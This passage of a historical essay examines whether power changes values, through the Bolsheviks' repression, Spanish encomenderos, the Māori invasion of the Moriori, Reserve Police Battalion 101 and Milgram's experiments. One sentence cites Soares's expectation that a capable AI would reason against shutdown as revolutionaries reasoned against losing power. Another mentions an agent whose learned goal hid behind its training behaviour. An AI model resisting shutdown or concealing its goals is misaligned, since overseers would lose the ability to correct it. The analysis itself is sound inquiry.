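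On 20 December the government created the Cheka, its first secret police. The Cheka had no formal power to execute anyone at first. Sovnarkom's *Decree on Establishment of the Extraordinary Commission to Fight Counter-Revolution* (1917) limited it to preliminary investigations, after which it had to send suspects to a tribunal. It could impose penalties itself, including confinement and the loss of ration cards. But ministers also ordered it to watch strikers, the press and the right wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries, the peasant party that had just won the most votes for the Constituent Assembly.

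The Bolsheviks had won only about a quarter of the vote for the Constituent Assembly. The revolutionary Victor Serge, who later joined them, wrote that the certainty of this defeat had embarrassed them. The Assembly met on 18 January 1918, and the government dissolved it the next day. The Central Executive Committee's *Dissolution of the Constituent Assembly* (1918) gives the official reasons. The parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the revolution, and the Socialist Revolutionaries had since split, so peasants who voted for them could not choose between the wing that supported the Bolsheviks and the wing that opposed them. The complaint was reasonable, but, as Luxemburg argued, it was a reason to hold new elections.

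Martov describes soldiers murdering prisoners in the first days of Bolshevik rule and local Chekas shooting people without trial in the months that followed. The revolutionary tribunals passed no death sentences for about six months. Then in June 1918 a new supreme tribunal tried Captain Shchastny, who had saved the Baltic Fleet from capture by bringing it through the ice from Helsinki. Trotsky had ordered the arrest and trial, and in *The First Betrayal* (1918) he accused Shchastny of encouraging rumours of a secret deal with Germany so that he could seize power. According to Martov, the judges refused to hear any defence witnesses, and Shchastny was dead ten hours after the verdict.

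Some of the Bolsheviks' allies protested that the revolution had abolished the death penalty. An editor's note to Trotsky's testimony quotes two replies from July 1918. Yakov Sverdlov, the head of state, said that the abolition had covered only soldiers at the front and was meant for peacetime. His reading was strained, since the decree had ended a wartime penalty in the middle of a war. Lenin said that no revolution had ever managed without shootings, and that it was hypocritical to accept the Cheka's executions but object to a court's.

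At the end of August 1918, an assassin killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and Lenin survived a shooting. The government responded with the Red Terror. In *State-Building*, the historian Lewis Siegelbaum reports more than 500 executions in Petrograd alone. The official total for the year was 6,300 in twenty provinces, which he thinks is probably too low. In January 1920, with its main enemies nearly beaten, the government again abolished the death penalty except at the front, but restored it within months, during a war with Poland.

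The last great challenge came from old supporters, the sailors at Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, who had helped the Bolsheviks take power. On 28 February 1921 they adopted *The Petropavlovsk Resolution* (1921, Marxists Internet Archive), in which they demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot; free speech for workers, peasants, anarchists and left-wing socialists; the release of socialist prisoners; and an end to the privileges of the Communist Party, as the Bolsheviks had renamed themselves in 1918. The anarchist Alexander Berkman observed in *The Kronstadt Rebellion* that these were the Bolsheviks' own slogans from 1917.

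The Red Army took the Kronstadt fortress on 18 March. Two days earlier, a party congress had passed a resolution banning factions. *On Party Unity* (Marxists Internet Archive, 1921) dissolved every organized group within the party and threatened to expel anyone who resisted. The congress cited the Kronstadt revolt as proof that enemies exploited disagreement. The leaders had now restricted first liberals, then other socialists, and finally members of their own party.

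### The aims they kept

Some founding aims fared much better. The landlords never got their estates back, although the government seized much of the peasants' grain during the civil war and Stalin forced them into collective farms a decade later. In December 1917 the government introduced civil marriage and easy divorce, and in 1920 it legalized abortion. A 1919 decree required illiterate people between 8 and 50 to learn to read. By 1939 more than four in five Soviet citizens over eight could read.

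None of these policies made it easier to remove the party from office, as free elections, a free press and independent soviets would have. Besides their political demands, the Kronstadt sailors wanted peasants to control their own land and livestock, and craftsmen to be free to work for themselves. The congress that banned factions also replaced grain seizures with a tax, and the government soon allowed private trade. Many Communists thought this a betrayal of communism. In responding to Kronstadt, the leaders thus gave up a large part of their economic programme but refused to risk their hold on power.

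This does not prove that the Bolsheviks had come to love power for its own sake. A sincere revolutionary could reason that losing power would mean losing everything else, including the land reform. Soares expects a capable AI system to reason about shutdown in much the same way. But this reasoning can justify breaking any promise that limits the person who made it.

### Whether the war forced them

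The Bolsheviks' defenders say that their enemies left them little choice. In *Why the Cheka was Created*, the Cheka leader Martin Latsis (1921) recalled officials sabotaging the government, army officers starting one uprising after another and railway workers planning a strike. Latsis had killings to justify, but in *The Show Trial of Countess Panina*, the American journalist Bessie Beatty (1918) also described enemies on every side. She thought the revolutionaries had never planned organized punishment and were distressed to find they could not will people into behaving well.

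By the summer of 1918 Germany occupied Ukraine and the Baltic provinces, Allied troops had landed, and anti-Bolshevik armies held large parts of the country. Some of these armies were also shooting prisoners. Luxemburg wrote that expecting a fine democracy under such conditions would be "demanding something superhuman".

The dates support this defence only in part. The executions did increase with the danger, but the press decree, the Cheka and the closing of the Assembly all came before the full-scale civil war that began in May and June 1918. Ida Mett (2023), in *The Kronstadt Uprising of 1921*, notes that the sailors rebelled three months after the war had ended on the European front. The government still had reason to worry in March 1921, because peasants were in revolt, the cities were hungry, and the sea ice would soon melt and let foreign ships reach Kronstadt. These dangers might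 excuse the assault, but they do much less to excuse a ban on organized disagreement among loyal party members, which lasted for most of the Soviet period.

The Bolsheviks created some of the pressure themselves. Ten days after taking power, several commissars resigned because Lenin would not share it with the other socialist parties. They warned that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only through political terror. When Lenin closed the Assembly, the Socialist Revolutionaries lost their peaceful route to office, and in June 1918 some of their deputies set up a rival government on the Volga.

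Historians still disagree about how much the war explains. Richard Pipes, in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), treats the terror as something Lenin intended from the start. Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks in Power* (2007), describes a party in Petrograd that was fairly open and often divided in 1917, and hardened as it improvised responses to repeated crises. Both accounts could be right if Lenin intended the terror from the start and his colleagues hardened later.

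### Whether the doctrine allowed it all along

There is good evidence that Lenin's views changed little. He had already written in *The State and Revolution* that the Paris Commune fell partly because it did not crush its opponents with enough determination. Trotsky later recalled that Lenin was angry when he heard about the decree abolishing the death penalty, and asked how anyone could make a revolution without shooting people. *What's the context?* (2017), an article on the British government's history blog, likewise concludes that Lenin had decided he needed a coercive organization before he founded the Cheka. If so, power revealed what he was already willing to do. When he voted against executions in Copenhagen, he may have been objecting only to those carried out by other people's governments.

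The theory also let his followers break promises without feeling that they had. Lenin held that freedom could not exist while any state existed, so repression during the transition to communism did not contradict the final aim. He promised that the state would wither away but declined to say how long the transition would last, so no delay could show that he had broken the promise.

Lenin's mistaken belief that the majority would be on his side made this worse. It had led him to expect little bloodshed. When most voters chose other parties, the leaders decided that peasants had voted on outdated lists. When the sailors later rebelled, the leaders decided that the sailors were helping the old ruling class. Both times, they could have admitted that they lacked a majority. People who reason like this can keep believing that they serve the majority whatever the majority does.

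But Marxists could draw the opposite conclusion from the same doctrine. Luxemburg also wanted a dictatorship of the proletariat, by which she meant rule by the whole working class with unlimited democracy. "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently," she wrote. She made a practical argument that nobody had a ready-made formula for socialism, so a government could correct its mistakes only if people were free to point them out. She predicted that without elections and a free press, a few dozen party leaders would rule while selected workers applauded their speeches.

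Rosa Luxemburg never had to govern, because right-wing militiamen murdered her in January 1919. Katerina Clark's *Rosa Luxemburg, "The Russian Revolution"* (2018) describes a continuing dispute over whether she changed her mind about Lenin's policies before she died. Her example shows that Marxism did not oblige anyone to close the Constituent Assembly, but it does not show that she would have kept it open in Lenin's place.

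Luxemburg also described how necessity could change the Bolsheviks' values. She thought the danger would come when they made "a virtue of necessity" and built a theory out of what circumstances had forced on them. By 1920 Trotsky was arguing that terror was no different in principle from armed insurrection, which every revolutionary accepted. The players in Rustichini and Villeval's games did something similar on a tiny scale.

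Emma Goldman (1924), in *My Further Disillusionment in Russia*, blamed the state itself. She was an anarchist deported to Russia by the United States, and she had defended the Bolsheviks before she saw them govern. She thought Lenin was a shrewd politician who would stop at nothing, but insisted that any other party in control of the government would have produced essentially the same result. Her main evidence is that the Bolsheviks tolerated independent soviets, trade unions and cooperatives while they were weak, and took control of them once they felt secure. That pattern is consistent with her theory, but equally consistent with the leaders having intended to take control from the beginning. Anarchists also expect every state to behave this way, so she was likely to see what happened as confirmation of her views.

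### Organization and oligarchy

In 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels predicted part of this from his study of the German Social Democrats, a socialist party in a country at peace. He had belonged to the party, which had about a million members and a strong commitment to internal democracy. *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, explains step by step how such a party comes under the control of its officials.

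A crowd of ten thousand cannot debate a wage claim, so the members choose delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. Early unions of Italian farm workers required a leader to win four-fifths of the votes, and he needed every member's signature before he could negotiate. As the organization grows, the work requires law, bookkeeping and public speaking, which most members have no time to learn. Delegates with these skills become hard to replace, and then become salaried professionals. They make more decisions in committee, and members receive only summaries. Michels called the result the "iron law of oligarchy", meaning rule by a few.

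Nobody in this account has to start out greedy or cruel, but Michels did think that leaders change. Elsewhere in the book, he argued that they come to identify the party with themselves. They also acquire a livelihood to protect. Of 141 students at the Social Democrats' training school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the party or the unions, 49 found such jobs as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Michels noticed that this last group tended to resent it.

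The soviets were especially open to this process because their elections were indirect. Voters chose local soviets, which sent delegates to provincial congresses, which sent delegates to a national one. If each body sends only supporters of its own majority, a party can control the national congress with the support of just over half the voters in just over half the local soviets in just over half the provinces. That is about an eighth of all voters (½ × ½ × ½). The real soviets gave minorities some seats, but each extra level still reduced voters' control over the people at the top.

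Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional officials tend to take control of large parties, but disputes that this is a law. Michels's theory also explains only part of the Russian case. It can explain how power became concentrated in a few dozen leaders, but not the shootings, since the German Social Democrats also became oligarchic and never created a Cheka.

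### Who rose, and who stayed

Selection probably explains some of the cruelty in the lower ranks, since a job that involves shooting people without trial repels most people and attracts a few. Martov found criminals, bribe-takers and former tsarist agents among those passing death sentences in the Chekas. Goldman adds that in 1921 some of the party's oldest members, who had risked their lives under the tsar, resigned in disgust or lost their places in a purge.

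It explains much less about the leaders. All six men whom Martov remembered from Copenhagen held high positions in 1918, when the executions began. One of them, Grigory Zinoviev, had left the party's Central Committee in November 1917 because he wanted to share power with other socialists. He soon returned, and he was running Petrograd during both the Red Terror and the Kronstadt revolt. Zinoviev's values are more likely than Lenin's to have changed, though he may simply have been frightened by the murder of his colleague, a Cheka chief, before the terror began.

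### Robespierre and Ortega

Maximilien Robespierre changed in a similar way during the French Revolution. On 30 May 1791 he asked the National Assembly to abolish the death penalty, which he called unjust and ineffective. In December 1792 he demanded the death of the deposed king, saying he still hated the penalty but that this case was an exception. From July 1793 he sat on the committee that directed the Terror, during which courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. In June 1794, seven weeks before his colleagues sent him to the guillotine, he supported a law that took away defendants' lawyers and let juries convict without hearing witnesses.

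Robespierre lived modestly and his admirers called him "the Incorruptible", so greed is an unlikely explanation. Like Sverdlov, he seems to have kept his principle for peacetime and widened the exception to it. France was also at war for most of this period.

Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua differs in that he once left office. His Sandinista movement overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in 1979, abolished the death penalty and taught hundreds of thousands of people to read. It also censored newspapers while fighting US-funded rebels. Ortega lost the 1990 election and handed over the presidency, then won it back in 2006 with 38% of the vote. He faced no comparable war in his second period in power, but he removed the limits on re-election, and his forces killed hundreds of people during the 2018 protests. In 2021 he jailed his main challengers and several old comrades. One of them, Hugo Torres, who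 had taken part in the 1974 raid that freed Ortega from prison, died in custody. Constitutional changes in 2025 made Ortega's wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president, lengthened their term to six years and gave them authority over the courts and the legislature.

War cannot explain Ortega's later repression, so his record is harder to excuse than Lenin's. He left office peacefully in 1990, but that does not prove he was once a democrat, because his country was exhausted, foreign observers were watching the vote, and his party kept its influence over the army. He may have learned from that defeat never to risk losing another election.

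### How revolutions usually turn out

Famous cases may be famous because they went badly. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way (2022) compared about twenty regimes produced by violent social revolutions since 1900, including those in Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. They mainly asked why such dictatorships last so long. In their account, a new government attacks powerful interests at home and abroad, and these fight back. Some regimes fall. Those that survive come out of the conflict with a united leadership, a loyal army and no organized rivals, so almost nobody can remove them.

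This supports the argument from war, except that here radical policies provoke the war. More cautious revolutionaries, such as those who took power in Bolivia in 1952, faced less resistance and built weaker regimes, and the army overthrew the Bolivian government in 1964. However, Levitsky and Way chose regimes that were already authoritarian, so their cases show how revolutionary dictatorships survive rather than how often idealists become dictators. Their comparison leaves out revolutionaries who stepped down, such as George Washington and Nelson Mandela.

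In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. A country had a 57% chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6% after a successful violent one.

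Later researchers have questioned how cleanly campaigns divide into violent and nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, showed that many supposedly nonviolent movements for democracy included riots. Alexei Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, argued that the advantage of nonviolence largely disappears once researchers count such riots and add campaigns that were missing from the data. These objections mostly concern whether campaigns win, and a movement whose members throw stones is still very different from one with an army.

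A more serious problem for the figures on democracy is that people choose their methods to suit their circumstances. Protesters are more likely to stay peaceful where the government is reluctant to shoot them, and such countries may have better prospects of democracy anyway. The method could also affect the outcome without changing anyone's values. The leader of a peaceful movement depends on millions of people who can return to the streets if he breaks his promises, whereas a victorious rebel commander already has the soldiers to keep them at home.

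## Spanish settlers in the Americas and the invasion of the Chatham Islands

Lenin and Ortega came to power promising to serve the people they later harmed. Conquerors usually rule strangers to whom they have promised nothing. If conquerors are brutal, their values may have changed, or those values may never have applied to strangers.

### The encomienda

After Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492, Spain founded its first lasting American colony on Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Men who had owned little in Spain soon commanded dozens or hundreds of Taíno, the island's Indigenous people.

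They did so mainly through the encomienda, from a Spanish word for entrusting. This was a royal grant that gave a settler, the encomendero, the labour or tribute of a particular chief and his people. Legally, the encomendero owned neither the people nor their land, and he had to provide them with protection and Christian teaching. In 1503 Queen Isabella ordered that the Taíno should work for wages, as free people.

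In practice the encomendero decided how hard the Indigenous people assigned to him worked. On Hispaniola he could send men to mine gold for months at a time, which left too few people to farm and their families short of food. In Mexico and Peru, where the Spanish conquered large states, encomenderos took maize, cloth and labour through the existing chiefs. A complaint to the king had to cross the Atlantic, and a reply could take a year.

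Caribbean governors often reassigned the grants, which gave encomenderos a reason to profit from them quickly. Suppose light work yields 10 a year indefinitely, while brutal work yields 20 a year for three years before the labourers die. An encomendero who expects to keep the labourers for twenty years earns 200 from light work and 60 from brutal work. If he expects to lose them in two years, he earns 20 from light work and 40 from brutal work. Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico, argued for permanent grants partly for this reason.

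Historians' estimates of the Taíno population of Hispaniola in 1492 range from about 100,000 to well over a million. In 1514, officials counted about 26,000. European diseases, which nobody spread on purpose, probably caused many of the deaths over those years. But the first recorded smallpox epidemic reached the island only in late 1518, so overwork, hunger and violence must have contributed a good deal.

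### A sermon and the laws that followed

Dominican friars arrived on Hispaniola in 1510, and in December 1511 one of them, Antonio de Montesinos, preached against the settlers. Bartolomé de las Casas, then a settler himself, later wrote the account translated as *The Cry of Montesinos* (2022). Montesinos told the congregation that they were living in mortal sin because of their cruelty to the Indigenous people. He asked, "Are these not men?" and whether the settlers were not obliged to love them as themselves. According to Las Casas, the sermon stunned many people and made some feel remorse, but converted nobody.

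Poole (1987) says in *Are They Not Men?* that the settlers had spent almost twenty years comfortably believing that God had given them the Indies for their own enrichment. They demanded a retraction, but Montesinos repeated his charges the following Sunday. The friars also refused absolution and communion to encomenderos who would not repent, according to AETH, an association for Hispanic theological education. For a believing Catholic, being refused these sacraments meant risking hell, yet hardly anyone gave up a grant.

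The dispute reached King Ferdinand, who issued the Laws of Burgos in December 1512. They kept the encomienda but required encomenderos to feed their workers properly, give them 40 days' rest after five months in the mines, and stop beating them or calling them dogs. They also barred women from working in the mines after the fourth month of pregnancy. The inspectors who were to enforce these rules were settlers, and the laws gave them Taíno labourers of their own.

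### Las Casas gives up his grant

Las Casas came to Hispaniola in 1502. He became a priest, accompanied the conquest of Cuba as a chaplain, and received an encomienda there. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he came across a verse in the biblical book of Ecclesiasticus, which *Thoughts on Bartolome de las Casas OP* gives as "The sacrifice of an offering unjustly acquired is a mockery". He concluded that the whole system was unjust, gave up his labourers and spent the rest of his life campaigning against it.

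*Prophet and Apostle* notes that this crisis of conscience came some twelve years after he arrived, and that the story depends on a history he wrote himself much later. He may have made the change sound more sudden than it was. But he publicly gave up a valuable grant and had nothing obvious to gain by it. His values improved after he had held nearly complete power over other people, which is the opposite of what Lord Acton would predict.

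His concern also had limits at first. In 1516 he proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the islands to spare the Indigenous people. He later realized that the Portuguese had enslaved Africans just as unjustly, and wrote that he was not sure his ignorance would excuse him before God.

### The New Laws and the revolt in Peru

Las Casas and his allies eventually persuaded Charles V, Ferdinand's grandson, to issue the New Laws of November 1542. These banned any further enslavement of Indigenous people and required officials and clergy to give up their encomiendas at once. Other settlers could keep theirs for life but could not pass them on to their heirs. In Peru, anyone who had played a leading part in the recent fighting between Spanish factions was to lose his encomienda immediately, which threatened a large share of the encomenderos.

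By then the settlers were strong enough to refuse the laws. In Mexico, the official who brought them suspended the most unpopular ones. In Peru, the first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, tried to enforce them, and the encomenderos rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother Francisco had conquered the country. Charles cancelled the ban on inheritance in October 1545, but the war continued, and in January 1546 Pizarro's army defeated and killed the viceroy near Quito. A new royal envoy later won over many rebels with pardons and executed Pizarro.

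Attempts to improve the treatment of Indigenous people partly succeeded. The ban on enslavement survived and courts later freed thousands of people, but the Crown could defeat the encomenderos only after it had given up the reform they hated most. AETH goes too far when it says that the attempts achieved nothing because settlers ignored the king's orders.

### Who the settlers' values covered

According to an older history in Project Gutenberg's collection, few of those who left Spain with high motives resisted greed and ambition once they arrived. That would mean their values changed, but almost nobody recorded what ordinary settlers were like before they sailed. Selection must also have mattered, because a dangerous voyage in search of gold appeals to some people much more than others.

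The settlers may not have needed to change their values to act as they did. Spaniards had already used encomiendas to rule conquered Muslims, they had enslaved many people in the Canary Islands, and wealthy households in Seville kept slaves. A man could be honest and kind to his neighbours in Spain and still believe he was entitled to force conquered non-Christians to work. Someone watching him there could not have told whether he objected to mistreating people in general or only people in his own community. Similarly, the makers of the game-playing agent that collected keys could not tell from its behaviour in training which goal it had learned.

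However, the settlers' religion also applied to how they treated people outside their own community. Montesinos was asking them to follow a commandment they already professed, and in 1500 the Crown had ordered the release of Taíno whom Columbus had sent to Spain as slaves. The Dominican friars lived on the same island as the settlers and belonged to the same Church, and they condemned the encomienda within about fifteen months of arriving. They had little to lose because they had taken vows of poverty, but those vows were not enough to make a friar take the Taíno's side. The head of the island's Franciscans had taken them too, and he travelled to Spain to argue for the settlers.

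Spanish conquerors in Peru also turned on one another, which suggests that they were not cruel only because their norms did not cover strangers. Hernando Pizarro executed Diego de Almagro, his brother Francisco's former partner, in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Francisco in 1541. In 1546, rebels led by another brother, Gonzalo, killed the viceroy, who was both a fellow Christian and the king's representative. Wealth and distance from the king's courts therefore seem to have weakened even the norms that clearly applied, at least among men who had chosen to live by conquest. Still, Spaniards killed each other in struggles for control of Peru, whereas they routinely worked Indigenous people to death. Their lack of concern for people outside their own group probably explains much of that difference.

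### The invasion of the Chatham Islands

The Chatham Islands lie about 900 km east of New Zealand's South Island. The Moriori, a Polynesian people who call the main island Rēkohu, had lived there for centuries, mostly without outside contact. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) records a Moriori tradition that an ancestor named Nunuku stopped a war between related groups and forbade killing. Men could still fight with staffs as thick as his two thumbs, but had to stop when anyone drew blood. In a ceremony for each new generation, a father handed his son an old weapon from the altar and explained that people had once killed with it. The boy then put it back.

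In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived in the Chatham Islands from Wellington on a British ship, bringing muskets. They had heard that the islands were good to settle and that the inhabitants would offer little resistance. According to *The British*, an article in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, the voyage had left them very weak and the Moriori nursed them back to health. The Moriori briefly had power over the newcomers and treated them kindly.

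The newcomers soon began to take possession of the land and killed some Moriori who resisted. About 1,000 Moriori men met at Te Awapātiki, on the east coast, to decide what to do. Te Ara reports that the younger men wanted to fight, since they outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, argued that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. After three days the council decided to offer peace and a share of the land. The invaders attacked when the men returned to their villages. (The deed dates the council to March 1836, although other accounts place it in 1835.)

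### How many died, and what people got wrong

The fullest record of the deaths comes from the Moriori themselves. In 1862 surviving elders listed everyone they could remember who had been alive in 1835, though they could not recall the names of many children. moriori.co.nz's *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) summarizes the list:

| | People | Share of those listed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed outright | 226 | 14% |
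| Died later | 1,336 | 80% |
| Survived | 101 | 6% |
| Total | 1,663 | 100% |

The summary describes those killed as one fifth of the population, which does not fit its own figures. New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* puts the number killed at around 300, or about a sixth of the population, and attributes this number to Māori accounts. But a Moriori witness gave the same number to a land court in 1870, in testimony quoted in Boast's *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (2010). In 1862 the island's magistrate put the number of survivors at 160, a figure that may include children born after the invasion.

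Some of the people on the list would have died within 27 years anyway, and according to Te Ara, European diseases killed many. But births would normally have replaced most of those who died. The invaders enslaved the survivors and, according to an official tribunal cited by the journalist Tony Verdon, forbade them to marry or have children. The elders believed that many had died of *kongenge*, or despair.

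The present-day Ngāti Mutunga of the islands have questioned the official history. New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* records that a committee considered their objections but kept the text, describing it as facts agreed between Moriori and the Crown.

The Moriori and Māori share Polynesian ancestors, and the distinct Moriori culture developed on the Chathams. But many New Zealanders grew up hearing that the Moriori were an inferior race who had lived in mainland New Zealand until the Māori drove them out, and who later died out. The government's *School Journal* printed versions of this story in 1916 and 1946. Tommy Solomon, whom many people called the last Moriori, died in 1933, yet more than 1,800 people identified as Moriori in the 2023 census. In September 2026 Parliament gave a first reading to a bill that would make Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga joint owners of the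 bed of the main island's lagoon, according to the New Zealand Government's *Progressing shared redress between Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri* (2026).

### A custom of conquest and a ban on killing

The invaders did not think they had broken any rule. Rakataau, a Ngāti Mutunga claimant, told the land court in 1870 that "we took possession of the land in accordance with our customs". When he mentioned killing those who ran away, he added, "but what of that". He had reason to stress custom, because the court recognized conquests made before 1840 as a basis for land title. It gave the Māori claimants more than 97% of the land. But the custom was real, and he described how his people had taken land in several parts of New Zealand before they sailed.

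Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama also had customs of restraint, but they did not extend them to the Moriori. On the mainland, conquerors often secured their rights to land partly by marrying into the defeated group, but on the Chathams the invaders generally prohibited such marriages. When the two groups fought each other for the best harbour around 1840, they seem to have held back because they had relatives on the other side. Obedience to chiefs and pressure from comrades may explain why some individuals killed, but not why the same people showed more restraint towards one enemy than another.

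The invaders' conduct later improved somewhat. Hirawanu Tapu, who had been enslaved as a boy and wrote down the 1862 petition, said the killing stopped when Christianity reached the islands. He was writing to a Christian governor, but he had little reason to flatter his former captors, and in the same letter he accused them of still keeping slaves. As with Las Casas, a new religious conviction seems to have restrained people who already had power, although here the killing ended long before slavery did. Britain had annexed the islands in 1842 but did not appoint an official there until 1854, and a magistrate declared the Moriori free only in 1863.

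The Moriori elders applied their ban on killing to armed strangers who did not accept it, although Nunuku had made it for feuding relatives who all did. The elders may also have doubted that staffs could defeat muskets, but Torea's recorded argument was about the covenant. The rule probably survived in part because each generation of boys had promised to keep it and because Nunuku had cursed anyone who broke it. The curse led the Moriori to expect a punishment that did not depend on any human authority.

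If Nunuku's purpose was to save lives, keeping his rule in 1836 probably defeated that purpose. A value can therefore survive a change of circumstances intact and still lead to disaster. But many Moriori today would not accept that the elders failed. In the deed, they say they are not a conquered people, because their ancestors kept their promise never again to take a human life.

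## Reserve Police Battalion 101 and ordinary people in extreme situations

The Spanish settlers profited from the people they mistreated, and many had emigrated to get rich. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, were mostly conscripts with little to gain from killing, and their commander told them they could refuse. They had power over their victims but almost none over where they went or what orders they received. Their case is therefore about how ordinary people's values hold up in a situation that is new to them.

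### Józefów

In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Browning (1991) reconstructed the events from interrogations, held in the 1960s and early 1970s, of 210 former members of the battalion. The battalion had about 500 men, with an average age of 39. Most of the rank and file were dockers, lorry drivers, clerks and the like from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. All had grown up before Hitler took power, so they had learned moral standards other than those of the Nazis.

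On 13 July 1942 the battalion reached the village of Józefów at dawn. Major Wilhelm Trapp had tears in his eyes as he explained the orders. The men were to round up 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. Trapp said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did, and a captain began shouting at him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve more men stepped forward. Between 2 and 3% of the battalion accepted the offer.

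Others avoided the killing less openly. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, loitered by the trucks or missed on purpose, and several stopped after their first few victims. Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in the Montréal Review in 2024) that 10% to 20% of the men did not become killers.

According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, the battalion carried out eight more mass shootings by November 1942 and was responsible for shooting more than 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000 by November 1943. Most of the 38,000 died in a final massacre at the Majdanek and Poniatowa camps, where Browning says other police did the shooting. The battalion's men helped make that massacre possible, but they did not personally shoot 38,000 people.

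Killing became easier for the men who had shot all day at Józefów. Some who had been horrified there later volunteered for firing squads and for the patrols that hunted Jews hiding in the forests. Lieutenant Gnade had once hurried his men home from Minsk to keep them from taking part in killings, but he later came to enjoy killing. This looks like real value change, but Browning concludes that the men's brutalization was an effect of their conduct rather than its cause.

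### Browning and Goldhagen

Browning gives most weight to conformity. The battalion had orders to kill, so a man who refused left the killing to his comrades and seemed to be reproaching them. He was also far from home and had nobody else to turn to. Most refusers therefore said they were too weak to shoot, not that shooting was wrong. Because of the war and years of propaganda, the men felt no obligations to Jews, which made it easier to conform.

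Careers mattered too. Two of the men who refused explained that they had good civilian jobs to return to and did not need promotion. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Argentina, where army officers with poor records were more likely to join the dictatorship's secret police, which offered them a way to save their careers.

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), the political scientist Goldhagen blamed beliefs that the killers already held. He argued that most Germans had long regarded Jews as a mortal danger and wanted to be rid of them, so the Nazi state only had to organize the killing. On this view, the policemen who killed at Józefów were acting in line with their values.

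Browning and Goldhagen argued over the evidence at a symposium, published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (1996). Goldhagen pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered, which obedience cannot explain. In the last weeks of the war, guards were marching prisoners away from a camp at Helmbrechts when one of Himmler's adjutants told them to stop killing Jews. They killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women anyway, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women.

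Browning replied with comparisons. The battalion included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. One witness remembered them at every killing operation after Józefów, and nobody recalled them refusing. In January 1943, some of the battalion's policemen were going to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and killed 12 to 15 elderly Poles, although they learned partway through that the policeman was only wounded. In the Belarusian town of Mir, a Jew passing as a Pole interpreted for 13 German policemen. He said that three of them never took part in operations against Jews, and that the policemen seemed to regard this work as dirty, though some were enthusiastic killers.

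This evidence counts against Goldhagen's claim that nearly all the killers wanted to kill, but it does not show that antisemitism was unimportant. Fourteen Luxembourgers and one witness make a small sample, and a reprisal against a dozen Poles is very different from genocide. The policemen said almost nothing about their attitude to Jews, but they had good reason to keep quiet, because German law treated racial hatred as a base motive that could make a killing murder. Both historians reject the killers' usual excuse that they would have faced dire punishment for refusing. No defendant in the post-war trials could document a single case of such punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

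Conviction probably mattered more among other perpetrators. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* summarizes a study of 1,581 presumed German war criminals, whose backgrounds put them towards the "real Nazi" end of the population, though prosecutors may have been more likely to pursue prominent Nazis. Swanström (2025), in *Ordinary Men or Ideological Executioners?*, found that most of the Finnish SS volunteers who committed atrocities came from an ideologically committed core. Westermann, in *Nazis*, describes research on German army units in which commanders' attitudes also helped determine whether a unit joined in genocide or refused.

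Wolfgang Hoffmann, one of the battalion's captains, led his company in mass killings. He later refused in writing to sign a pledge that his men would not steal, because he felt the request insulted his honour. Like the Spanish settlers, he still had moral standards but did not apply them to the people he was killing.

### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary Americans would go in hurting someone when told to. Volunteers at Yale University believed they were helping with a study of memory. The experimenter told them to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for each mistake, moving up through 30 switches to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor, who cried out, demanded to leave and eventually fell silent. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prompts, beginning with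 a polite request to continue.

In the best-known version, 25 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. But Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 volunteers and found that fewer than half (43.6%) did so. The results varied enormously:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 |
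| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer held the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow volunteers (actors) refused | 4 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Volunteer chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

When volunteers in Milgram's experiments could choose the voltage, almost nobody gave severe shocks, so a hidden wish to hurt people does not explain why many gave them when ordered to. Similar people behaved very differently depending on how close the victim was and what others were doing. The same factors affected the policemen, who found deporting people to their deaths much easier than shooting them at close range.

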